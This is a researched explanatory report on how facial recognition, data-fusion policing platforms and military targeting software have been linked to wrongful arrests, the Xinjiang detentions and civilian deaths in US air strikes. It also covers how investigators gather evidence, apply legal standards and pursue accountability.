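# AI surveillance and targeting systems in human rights violations, and how accountability is pursued

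## The systems, the rights they affect and the parties involved

Police forces, immigration agencies and armies use software to identify people, rank them by suspicion and propose targets for attack. Facial recognition links a picture of a face to a name. Data-fusion platforms join separate databases and flag people or places for police attention. Military decision-support systems gather data and recommend people or places as targets, while a human formally decides. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have tied such systems to wrongful arrests, mass detention and the killing of civilians. Governments and vendors dispute many of these accounts, often over how much the software contributed. Holding someone responsible therefore requires knowing how the software works and where a person could have caught a mistake.

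### Facial recognition

The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes a facial recognition algorithm as having three parts. A detector finds the face in a picture, then crops and straightens it. A neural network turns the cropped face into a template, which is a list of numbers. A comparator calculates a similarity score from the distance between two templates, with closer templates scoring higher. The output is a score rather than a yes or no because no two photographs of a face are identical, and differences in light, angle, expression and camera noise change the numbers.

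People can easily mistake the score for a probability. Each developer has its own scale (0 to 1 is common, but one runs from 0 to 19,000), and no standard defines a strong match. An officer who takes 0.9 to mean "90 per cent sure" is wrong, and the National Academies warn that such misreadings can bias whoever compares the two faces afterwards. The cropped image is also small, often 112 pixels square, and at that size the scars and moles that a trained examiner would use to rule somebody out are usually no longer visible.

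A one-to-one comparison checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as at a passport gate. Police mostly run one-to-many searches, in which the software compares one face, the probe image, with every face in a database and ranks the closest matches. In a retrospective search, the probe is a still image of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop camera. In an officer-initiated search, it is a photograph an officer has just taken with a phone. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, the people police have set the system to look for.

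The operator can set a threshold, the minimum similarity score a face must reach for the software to return it. False matches arise mainly when the person in the probe image is not in the database. With a high enough threshold, such a search correctly returns nobody, but without one the software returns the most similar faces it has. The National Academies report that criminal investigators usually search without a threshold, which leaves the officer who reviews the list as the only safeguard.

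Picture quality matters about as much. With good photographs, the best algorithms of 2023 found the right entry among 12 million mugshots in 99.9 per cent of searches, but accuracy falls sharply with poor ones. Given one heavily blurred picture, an algorithm ranked the right person sixteenth. That is technically impressive and gives a detective a useful lead, but someone still has to rule out the 15 people ranked higher.

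In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software used with the Police National Database at different match thresholds, on a set of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches and found the right person in 91.9 per cent of searches for people who were in the database. At 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04 per cent of white subjects, 4.0 per cent of Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent of Black subjects. The rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent.

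A higher threshold gives the police fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that some forces complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to keep using the biased one. The Home Office admitted the bias and said it had acted on the laboratory's review. That choice affects the people whose custody photographs are on file, more than 19 million images in all, because a false match in a retrospective search wrongly identifies one of them as the unknown person in the picture.

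Newer software can do much better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on that product's scale. However, the photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and the images police use are not always that good. Neither test covered the officer's check of the result.

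### Data-fusion policing platforms

In the Carnegie Council's *Mapping the Impact of Data Fusion on Freedom, Security, and Human Rights*, the technology scholar Chris Gilliard describes data fusion as combining data from many surveillance devices, such as licence-plate readers, microphones sold as gunshot detectors, body cameras and doorbell cameras. Police platforms add government records. The software links entries that seem to concern the same person, car, phone or address. An analyst then runs a search, or the software applies a rule or a score, to produce a list, map or alert that an officer may act on.

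Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, examined such platforms in *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). Police in the state of Hesse were using one, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year. The court held that such analysis interferes with privacy in two ways. It reuses data that the police collected for another purpose, and it produces new knowledge about a person that was in no single database, which can come close to a full profile. The interference grows with the breadth of the data, the margin of error, the likelihood of discrimination and the difficulty of tracing how the software linked the data. A witness or neighbour whose details entered a police file years ago may turn up as a suspect and may never find out why. The court said it was judging what the statutes allowed, not what officers had done with them, and noted that the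 technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist.

One American example is ELITE, a tool that the company Palantir is developing for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, it maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each one and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026) reports that some of the data come from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security answered Fortune's questions about how ICE uses the tool. The score, as reported, rates only the address, so a high score does not mean that agents have lawful grounds to detain the person who lives there. The best-known platform that flags people for detention is China's IJOP,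 which police use in Xinjiang.

### Military decision-support systems

Armies call the process that leads to an attack a targeting cycle. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, simplify it to four phases: setting goals; finding targets and choosing the means of attack; carrying out the mission; and assessing the result. Armies already use decision-support software in the last three phases. It can filter information, forecast what an enemy will do, or recommend a course of action. Well-known examples are Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli military uses in Gaza to score people and list buildings respectively, and the US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir.

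Airwars is a group that tracks civilian harm. Its *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows the targeting cycle through a fictional strike that uses real types of software.

1. Sensing. Algorithms scan satellite images for unusual activity and flag twelve sites in a month. At one of them, a disused community centre, unmarked trucks come and go, so the army tracks every phone that enters.
2. Identification. A phone there sends a text message. The machine translation contains the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is away. Telecoms records tie the phone to a man of 30, and a scoring system that draws on his calls, social media contacts and movements rates him seven out of ten. Seven is the cut-off for membership of the enemy force.
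3. Selection. Because the threat seems imminent, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. Command signs off and sends a drone. Its software labels four figures as males of military age and their loads as crates, and the analyst recommends a strike.
4. Strike. Software can track the target's position up to the attack and suggest which weapon to use.
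5. Assessment. Software can help to estimate the damage afterwards and feed the after-action report.

A human approves every important step in that story, but the humans lack time, a translator and any independent source, and each approval relies on the output of the tool before it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, causes harm in conditions like these. Human Rights Watch's analysis of the Israeli tools cites studies in which people kept trusting automated outputs even when other information contradicted them.

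An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so a false identification can kill directly. A false output from a decision-support system causes harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it. Human Rights Watch accordingly classes the Israeli tools as data-processing systems, not autonomous weapons, but argues that they raise similar problems. The distinction is not always clear in practice. The US Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages the target by itself, so an investigator would need to know which mode was on.

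The distinction also determines which negotiations matter. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 they again failed to open treaty negotiations, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. A group of experts now has until the end of 2028 to draft a text that may or may not be binding. Even a binding treaty on weapons that fire without human intervention would not by itself cover software that leaves the decision to a person, so existing law has to govern that software.

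### The rights at stake and the law that applies

Human rights law is the set of treaties and customary rules governing how states must treat people, in peace and in war. The main treaty for these systems is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects life, liberty, privacy, peaceful assembly, equality before the law and fair trial. Facial recognition can affect nearly all of these rights. A false match can deprive someone of their liberty, and error rates that differ between groups may be discriminatory. Cameras at a demonstration may deter people from attending. Defendants who never learn that software identified them cannot contest the identification at trial. Data fusion affects privacy first, then liberty and the presumption of innocence once police act on a flag. Military targeting, which also relies on surveillance, threatens the right to life.

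The law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs whom and what a party may attack in an armed conflict, and how. It does not apply to ordinary policing. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and avoid disproportionate attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the traditional guardian of this law. According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, the rules cover every means and method of warfare, including AI, and humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

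"Proportionality" means different things in human rights law and the law of war. In human rights law, it requires a fair balance between an interference with a right, such as a search of someone's data, and the aim of that interference. In the law of war, it forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, so an attack can kill civilians and still be lawful.

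Human rights law and the law of war can both apply to one case. Human Rights Watch holds that the law of war controls once hostilities begin, and that "arbitrary" interference with privacy may then have a different meaning than in peacetime. But it finds that Israel gathered data on Gaza's residents before the war in ways that appear to violate their right to privacy, and that some of this data now informs military operations. The data collection and any attack that relies on it would need separate legal tests.

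### Who takes part, and what accountability requires

Many parties are involved between the collection of data and the harm. With ELITE, the state is the United States, the agency is ICE, the operator is the official who uses the map, and the vendor is Palantir. Medicaid is one data supplier, and companies can be suppliers too. *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (University of Michigan Ford School, 2026) describes how ICE contracted for licence-plate data from Flock Safety, which has sold nearly 80,000 cameras to police, shops, schools and churches. Local officers had been searching Flock's database for "illegal immigration" before any official contract existed, some of them in states that forbid local police to enforce immigration law. In war, the parties also include a commander, who approves the attack or sets the rules for it, and sometimes an assisting state, which provides weapons, intelligence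 or technology to the attacking state.

One company may fill several of these roles. *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026), from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes how the vendors Axon, Flock and Motorola Solutions each aim to sell police a single system for cameras, emergency calls and other data. Cloud hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google store police data on their servers. The ACLU warns that weak safeguards would let company employees misuse these data or alter evidence. It does not report that this has happened, but the risk matters to an investigator whose best records are held by a vendor.

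Accountability has four parts. The first is finding the facts. The second is assigning responsibility, which includes attribution, the legal step of treating an act as the act of a particular state, person or company. The third is a sanction, which penalizes the wrongdoer with, for example, a prison sentence, a fine or a lost contract. The fourth is a remedy for the victim, which should include the truth, an end to the violation, compensation, and measures against repetition. A case often produces some of these without the others. For example, the German court provided a remedy for everyone in the databases without punishing anyone. It struck down Hamburg's provision, which the police there had never used, and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its own, under strict limits in the meantime.

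A case starts with proof that an automated system contributed to the harm, whether to one person or to a whole population under surveillance. The next step is to test the conduct against human rights law and domestic law for police searches and arrests, or against the law of war for attacks. Both steps come before dividing responsibility among states, commanders, operators and vendors and choosing where to bring the claim. Courts may hear cases against states, officials or companies. Regulators, trade controls and investors can put pressure on a company that no court will reach. The last step is to change the rules so that future investigators have records to examine and future victims have somewhere to bring a claim.

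## Showing that an automated system played a part in the harm

Victims of an air strike or a wrongful arrest rarely know whether software helped select them, and sometimes the armed force responsible cannot say either. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a labourer named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends when US forces attacked their vehicle. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

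A role for software became public only in 2026. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to report that software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The software came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that uses computer vision to find people, vehicles and other objects in images and video. Soldiers can view its detections alongside other data on the Maven Smart System.

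### Use, error and causation

The claim that AI killed Barakat's friends requires separate evidence that US forces used Maven, that Maven erred, and that its error caused the deaths. Manson's reporting supports the first point but offers little support for the second, because Maven reportedly detected a vehicle and there was a vehicle. If the men in it were no threat, the mistake was to treat them as one, and in Shabibi's account the commander made that decision.

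Even so, the software may have contributed to the deaths, because the human observers had missed the vehicle and there might have been no attack without the detection. A system can therefore contribute to a wrongful killing while working as designed, and an investigator who looks only for a malfunction will overlook its role. The vendor is more likely to be responsible for the deaths if the software was defective, and the commander if the detection was correct but the decision based on it was bad.

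Airwars describes military AI as many overlapping algorithms rather than one overarching programme, and a single strike may involve several of them. Saying that AI was "used" in a strike is therefore vague. An investigator has to establish which algorithm produced which output, and who relied on it.

It can also be unclear whether a system "erred", because face search software run without a match threshold can point the police to an unrelated person while following its settings exactly.

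Whether an automated system caused a harm depends on what would have happened without its output. If a witness had already identified the man the system flagged, the police might have arrested him anyway. After a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reported that the school had been on an AI-generated target list and that officials blamed human error, and both could be true.

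### Where the evidence comes from

Official statements are the easiest evidence to get, but most concern AI in general. According to The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, confirmed that the military uses AI to process large amounts of data and said that humans make the final targeting decisions. His statement establishes that the command uses such tools, but it doesn't connect them to any particular strike. Officials may also overstate a new tool's role when promoting it, or understate it when answering questions about a death.

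Contracts and budgets show which agency bought what and when, but not whether anyone used the product on a given day. They can also miss some uses, such as the immigration searches of Flock's database made before ICE's contract.

Insiders can describe what happens between the system's recommendation and the human decision. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) quotes an Israeli intelligence source on checking Lavender's output: "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage." Outsiders have few other ways to learn how carefully people checked. But insiders are often anonymous, and one person's experience may not hold for other units or months.

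Leaked or officially released internal files can record the reasons for a decision. Airwars found in declassified documents that US forces had attacked a vehicle on 11 May 2017 because of its speed, and that officials reviewing the footage quickly identified the dead as children. The military had admitted two civilian deaths within months, but it released the document more than three years later. Leaked files need to be authenticated, and whoever releases a file can choose what to leave out.

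Researchers can also reverse-engineer a copy of the software, as Human Rights Watch did with the police app for China's IJOP. This reveals what the software can collect and flag, but not what an officer did with it in a particular case. Satellite images can help date the damage from an attack and show what stood on the site beforehand, but they cannot show why the attacker chose it.

A court can order an agency or company to hand over records, but the claimant first needs enough evidence to bring a case, and governments can resist disclosure on national security grounds. The most valuable records to request are the system's logs. A good log would include the software version, the input, the output with its score, the name of the person who saw it, and how long that person took to act. An investigator could use such a log to prove that the system was used and to compare its output with the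 facts, though only the person who accepted the output can explain why they did so. The US military ought to have some records of this kind, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which adopted Project Maven, has created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products, according to The Independent.

### The Berkeley Protocol and standards of proof

Much of what outsiders can gather is open-source information, which is anything a member of the public can lawfully see, request or buy. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published a guide to handling it, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, in 2020 and a final version in 2022.

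Andrea Fortuna's *Berkeley Protocol* (2025) sets out the guide's six phases of an investigation. Suppose someone posts a video of a street after an air strike. The investigator finds it through a search (online inquiry) and decides whether it is relevant and plausible enough to keep (preliminary assessment). The investigator then captures the video with its web address and the time (collection) and stores a copy that nobody can alter unnoticed (preservation). Next, the investigator checks who filmed it, where and when, for instance by matching buildings with satellite images (verification), and finally works out what it adds to the other evidence (investigative analysis).

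Investigators need to preserve digital evidence because posts disappear and files are easy to edit. They often record a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, which changes if anyone edits the file. They also keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the item, because a court may refuse to admit evidence without one. AFCEA's *The Berkeley Protocol* lists another principle, identifying the investigation's end goal, such as a criminal prosecution. That goal determines how strong the proof has to be.

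The UN manual *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions on International Human Rights and Humanitarian Law* (2015) describes the standards of proof that inquiries use. Most UN inquiries make findings on "reasonable suspicion" or "reasonable grounds to believe". For the commission on North Korea, reasonable grounds meant a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that the event had occurred. A few inquiries, such as the 2011 commission on Libya, have used the balance of probabilities, meaning that something is more likely than not. Aksenova and Bergsmo note that criminal trials, which decide whether an individual is guilty, require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A UN inquiry may therefore make a finding against an army on evidence that would not be enough to convict any of its officers.

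Whatever the standard of proof, the manual advises investigators to seek two other independent and reliable sources for each piece of information, though one other may be enough if the first is a reliable primary source. Independence is easy to misjudge. For example, ten news articles that rely on one interview count as one source. The standard also applies to each claim separately, so certainty that a missile killed a man does not help prove that software chose the target.

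### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was a 20-year-old student in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the US military struck more than 85 targets at seven facilities in Iraq and Syria, after an attack in Jordan had killed three US service members. According to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), a joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars, al-Rawi stepped outside after hearing noise overhead, and a US missile destroyed a car next to him. His brother Anmar had to identify the remains.

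Airwars had already compiled a file on the strike from 34 sources, including Facebook condolences, local journalism and Iraqi government statements. Most sources described al-Rawi as a civilian, but one Facebook post listed him among the "martyrs" of a militia brigade, so Airwars counted him only in its maximum figure for civilian deaths. The US military later accepted that he was a civilian.

The evidence about AI comes from an interview that Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, gave later that month. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* (2024) paraphrased Moore as saying that machine-learning algorithms had helped to narrow down targets for the more than 85 strikes. The direct quotation was more general: "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." Moore also said that Maven helped to find potential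 targets but not to verify them, and that a human checked every step involving AI.

The military took much longer to acknowledge the death. In May 2024, the US-led task force for Iraq and Syria still listed the case as open (CJTF-OIR, 2024). On 31 December, the task force accepted in its *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (CJTF-OIR, 2024) that a US strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. But the report gave a combined figure for al-Qaim and for al-Mayadeen in Syria, so readers could not tell where each person had died. A condolence letter dated 29 January 2025 named al-Rawi but did not describe the strike.

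The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025), released that July, finally attributed the death of one man to the al-Qaim strike. Airborne sensors had observed the strike clearly, but the unit involved had not interviewed witnesses or visited the site. A decision on payment was still pending. Anmar told the investigators in 2026 that the US military had not compensated the family.

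Airwars and The Independent asked CENTCOM whether AI was the source of the error. A spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but also that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) treats these answers as apparently contradictory, but they are compatible if the investigators never looked for AI. That seems likely, because Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. The denial is therefore weak evidence that AI was not used.

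Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the "no way of knowing" answer implies that the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments. It is also possible that the records exist in classified systems that the spokesperson had not consulted.

There are reasonable grounds to believe that Maven helped to find targets for the operation, because a senior official reportedly said so before this dispute arose. The evidence for this particular strike is weaker, because the AI link comes from a single interview, and helping to "narrow down" a set of targets does not necessarily mean contributing to each one. Airwars' file also cites an American official who said that US forces hit a few "dynamic targets" that appeared only as the mission began. Those targets would not have been on a list drawn up beforehand.

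No public evidence shows that the software erred. US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in some conditions, and Airwars applies that figure to desert terrain like western Iraq. Low accuracy makes an error more plausible but does not show that one occurred here. It is also unclear whether the car was the intended target. If it was, and al-Rawi was a bystander, the mistake may have been a failure to notice him or a bad estimate of the danger to civilians nearby, and Moore did not describe Maven as doing either job. CENTCOM maintains that its analysts made no errors in vetting the target or estimating the collateral damage. Without the targeting file, nobody outside the military can test that claim or establish what caused the death. Airwars suggests that al-Rawi is the first civilian whom the US military has accepted killing in an AI-assisted strike, which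 is plausible but unproved.

### Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

When individual cases lack records, an investigator can look for a pattern across many strikes. Airwars and The Intercept published such an analysis for Somalia in November 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars' version of the article, reports that the US military introduced Maven at Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Airwars already had a database of US strikes in the country since 2007, built from military statements, news reports, photographs, social media and internal documents (The Intercept, 2020). The analysis compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The first three rows below come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the article, and the last row follows from them.

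| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 or so deaths came from strikes being deadlier on average. The share of strikes with reported harm rose less sharply than minimum deaths, from about nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153, and that difference could plausibly be due to chance.

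Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Looser rules could increase both strikes and civilian deaths without any new software. At about the same time, the military came to rely more on private contractors. A senior Somali security official quoted in The Nation's *Death From Above* also said there was not enough intelligence to justify the strikes.

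Maven may also have increased the number of strikes, since it is partly meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. The comparison cannot separate this effect from that of the looser rules, because the two changes came so close together and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules. The Intercept acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large enough sample of cases.

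The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a stricter estimate of 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only reports that Airwars graded as fair or that US forces confirmed. The minimum of 91 is lower than the 104 deaths in the two study periods combined, so the November figures probably include weaker reports. US forces have confirmed only five deaths. Part of that gap may come from how US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, classifies the dead. A document obtained by The Intercept (2019) and remarks by a former commander together suggested that the command may count every military-age man killed in a strike as a combatant.

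Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somalia figures do not support that claim, but they do not refute it either, because civilian deaths under the looser rules might have been even higher without the software. Palantir's claim has some support from a defence official, who said in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) that a Maven-based tool for mapping the civilian environment gave civilians a "better layer of protection".

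Anyone who repeats the analysis for the current campaign will have fewer official records to check it against. According to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), Africa Command counted at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first 11 months of 2026, but in 2025 it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. According to an unreleased Pentagon report obtained by The Intercept, the department also abandoned a database of civilian harm and cut the staff of its civilian protection centre from 40 to nine during 2025.

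## Documenting surveillance used to persecute a population

Airwars could check its figures for Somalia against statements by the US military, but investigators of mass surveillance in Xinjiang, a region of about 26 million people in north-western China, mostly get denials from the Chinese government. The UN human rights office began asking for access in 2018. Its High Commissioner visited in May 2022, but the office still could not check on the ground whether the region's detention centres had closed (OHCHR, 2022). The evidence against the Chinese government therefore comes from a copied police app, leaked files, satellite images, official publications and the accounts of people who left.

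Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, make up about 45 per cent of the region's population. Uyghur rioters killed nearly 200 people in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2009, and attackers later killed dozens of civilians in other Chinese cities. In 2014, the government launched a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism and what it calls religious extremism. From 2017, officials sent very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims to guarded "vocational education and training centres", which the government calls schools.

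In international criminal law, persecution means severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of the group they belong to. Proving it requires evidence of how severe the treatment was and why the authorities targeted the victims. Investigators have to establish the software's role separately.

### Taking apart a police app

A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplies Xinjiang's police with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). According to procurement documents, the platform takes in data from checkpoints, visitor registers at housing estates and schools, cameras (some with facial recognition), and "wifi sniffers", which record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers.

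Officials use a phone app to exchange information with the platform. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains how the group obtained a copy of the app and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer it. Cure53 examined the source code and rebuilt many of the app's screens, and a person who knew the app recognised the screenshots. The investigators had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they saw the forms officers fill in but no records of real people.

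If a household uses more electricity than the IJOP treats as normal, the system sends an officer an alert with the dates and the meter reading. The officer visits, asks why and picks an answer from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation or "no explanation". The officer then records whether the police should investigate further.

The platform also flagged people who bought petrol for a car registered to somebody else, whose phone had gone "off-grid", who had stayed abroad "for too long", or whose relatives had obtained a new phone number. During a visit, the app prompted officers to record any use of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp. At checkpoints, machines could identify people by their face, identity card or phone, and officers then received instructions through the app to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

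Few of these rules mention religion or ethnicity, and the platform appears to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang, so the code alone does not prove discrimination. The evidence of discrimination comes from what officials did with the alerts and from reports to the UN office that Uyghurs had to queue at checkpoints while other people used "green channels".

Human Rights Watch found from the app's code that much of the IJOP seemed to run on simple conditional rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the vehicle's registered owner. The document expert James Mulvenon, by contrast, described the IJOP to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) as a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgment. Little is known about how the central system works, so it may do more than the app reveals. But there is much stronger evidence that an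 automated system flagged people than that it predicted anything.

The app also contained code from Face++, a Chinese facial recognition company. Human Rights Watch confirmed that this code did not work, and the company says it has no relationship with the IJOP. An investigator who relied on the code alone could have wrongly named Face++ as a supplier. Such mistakes can have serious consequences, since the US government has restricted exports to Chinese camera and AI firms over Xinjiang, and plaintiffs have sued the American company Cisco over an earlier Chinese police network.

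### From a flag to a camp

The China Cables, leaked documents that ICIJ published in November 2019, provided some of the evidence of what happened to people the platform flagged. The Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" that week, and local officials reported what they had done about them.

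| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |

The numbers are slightly inconsistent. The four outcomes leave 419 people unaccounted for, and in the English translation the prefectures' own totals add up to 24,612. Neither discrepancy changes the main result that about two in three flagged people lost their liberty. The bulletin also lists six problems that officials met when checking names, none of which is that someone was flagged by mistake. Some people had moved away or died, for example, and students and public officials were "difficult to handle".

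The bulletin told officials to treat people according to the number and seriousness of their "tags". If someone still seemed unreliable after a visit, officials were to put that person back into the platform for tracking, which could lead to more alerts about them.

China's embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Mulvenon, who works for a contractor to US intelligence agencies, said they matched every template for classified Chinese documents he had seen. OHCHR reviewed files from this and several other leaks. It judged some highly likely to be authentic, could not verify others, and did not rely on any of them as the only source for a finding.

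The bulletins give totals without names. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses the Aksu List, a leaked spreadsheet that names more than 2,000 detainees from one prefecture and gives the reason for each detention. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives. Human Rights Watch also checked 27 Chinese mobile numbers and found 14 on the messaging service WeChat, where most of the accounts seemed to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. A search of court records for 20 people whose crimes appeared on the list found nothing, but the official database of verdicts is far from complete, so this is weak evidence about whether the list is authentic.

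One entry concerns a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms T. The IJOP had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached Ms T's sister, who said that police had interrogated Ms T around the time of the recorded detention and had asked specifically about the sister. This is unusually good evidence because it connects a particular IJOP flag to a particular detention and a witness outside China supports it.

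Other people were on the list for studying the Quran without permission, using a file-sharing app or repeatedly switching off their phones. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10 per cent of the detentions but did not accuse any of these detainees of violence. Roughly four in five of them were on the list because of a relative.

Officials were supposed to check each flag. One who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch that he and his colleagues had too many checks to do them properly. At first, he said, the police detained anyone the checkers marked as suspicious. Later, the checkers asked leading questions ("You didn't go anywhere?") and recorded that all was well, so careless checks could also spare people. He also described arrest quotas, which led officers to pick up drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people they thought lazy.

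The quotas suggest that the government would have detained many people without any software. The policy also predated the platform. Local authorities reportedly began handing out a list of 75 signs of "religious extremism", such as suddenly giving up alcohol, in December 2014, more than a year before CETC announced its contract. But a neighbour using that list would not have known about Ms T's four phone calls. The IJOP made the campaign faster and wider but did not cause it, and in some individual cases the flag was probably decisive.

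### The UN assessment and the vote against a debate

OHCHR published its assessment on 31 August 2022. It had interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in facilities there. It had also compared their accounts with official documents, satellite images and the leaks. China never formally answered OHCHR's request for data.

OHCHR concluded that "large-scale arbitrary detention" had occurred in the training centres, at least from 2017 to 2019. Because China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, OHCHR relied mainly on treaties that China has joined and on customary law, which bans arbitrary detention everywhere. The wave of detentions began in April 2017, but Xinjiang's laws did not authorise the centres until October 2018. Officials detained people for lawful conduct, and none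 of the former detainees OHCHR interviewed had seen a lawyer. OHCHR added that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". A prosecutor would still have to prove who ordered them and with what intent.

Its findings on the software are more cautious. It wrote that the available documents "suggest key elements of a consistent pattern" of electronic surveillance, in which a flag could lead to police follow-up and possibly to a camp. It could not confirm how many people China had detained. One leaked set of police spreadsheets covers about 286,000 residents of a single county, and analysis of it suggests that about 12 per cent of the county's ethnic minority adults were in some form of detention in 2018.

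In its reply, quoted by WorldECR (2022), China said that the assessment "distorts China's laws and policies" and exceeded the office's mandate. The government says that the centres prevented terrorism, that trainees were free to leave, and that all had "graduated" by December 2019. But none of the former detainees OHCHR interviewed had been able to leave a centre or go home for a visit. The government also says there have been no terrorist attacks in Xinjiang since 2016, but even if the camps were the reason, that would not make the detentions lawful.

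Official rebuttals have sometimes supported part of the case they disputed. In April 2021, the authorities responded to a public database in which relatives had listed 12,050 people. They called 1,342 of the entries fabricated and said that 6,962 people were living normally, but confirmed that courts had convicted 3,244. They did not release the names or the judgments, so families could not check these claims.

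On 6 October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against holding a debate on the assessment. The motion did not ask members to endorse the findings or set up an inquiry. Before the vote, China's ambassador warned that other developing countries would be the next targets. The result spared China a debate but did not refute any of the evidence. By contrast, the Council created an investigative mission for Iran the following month.

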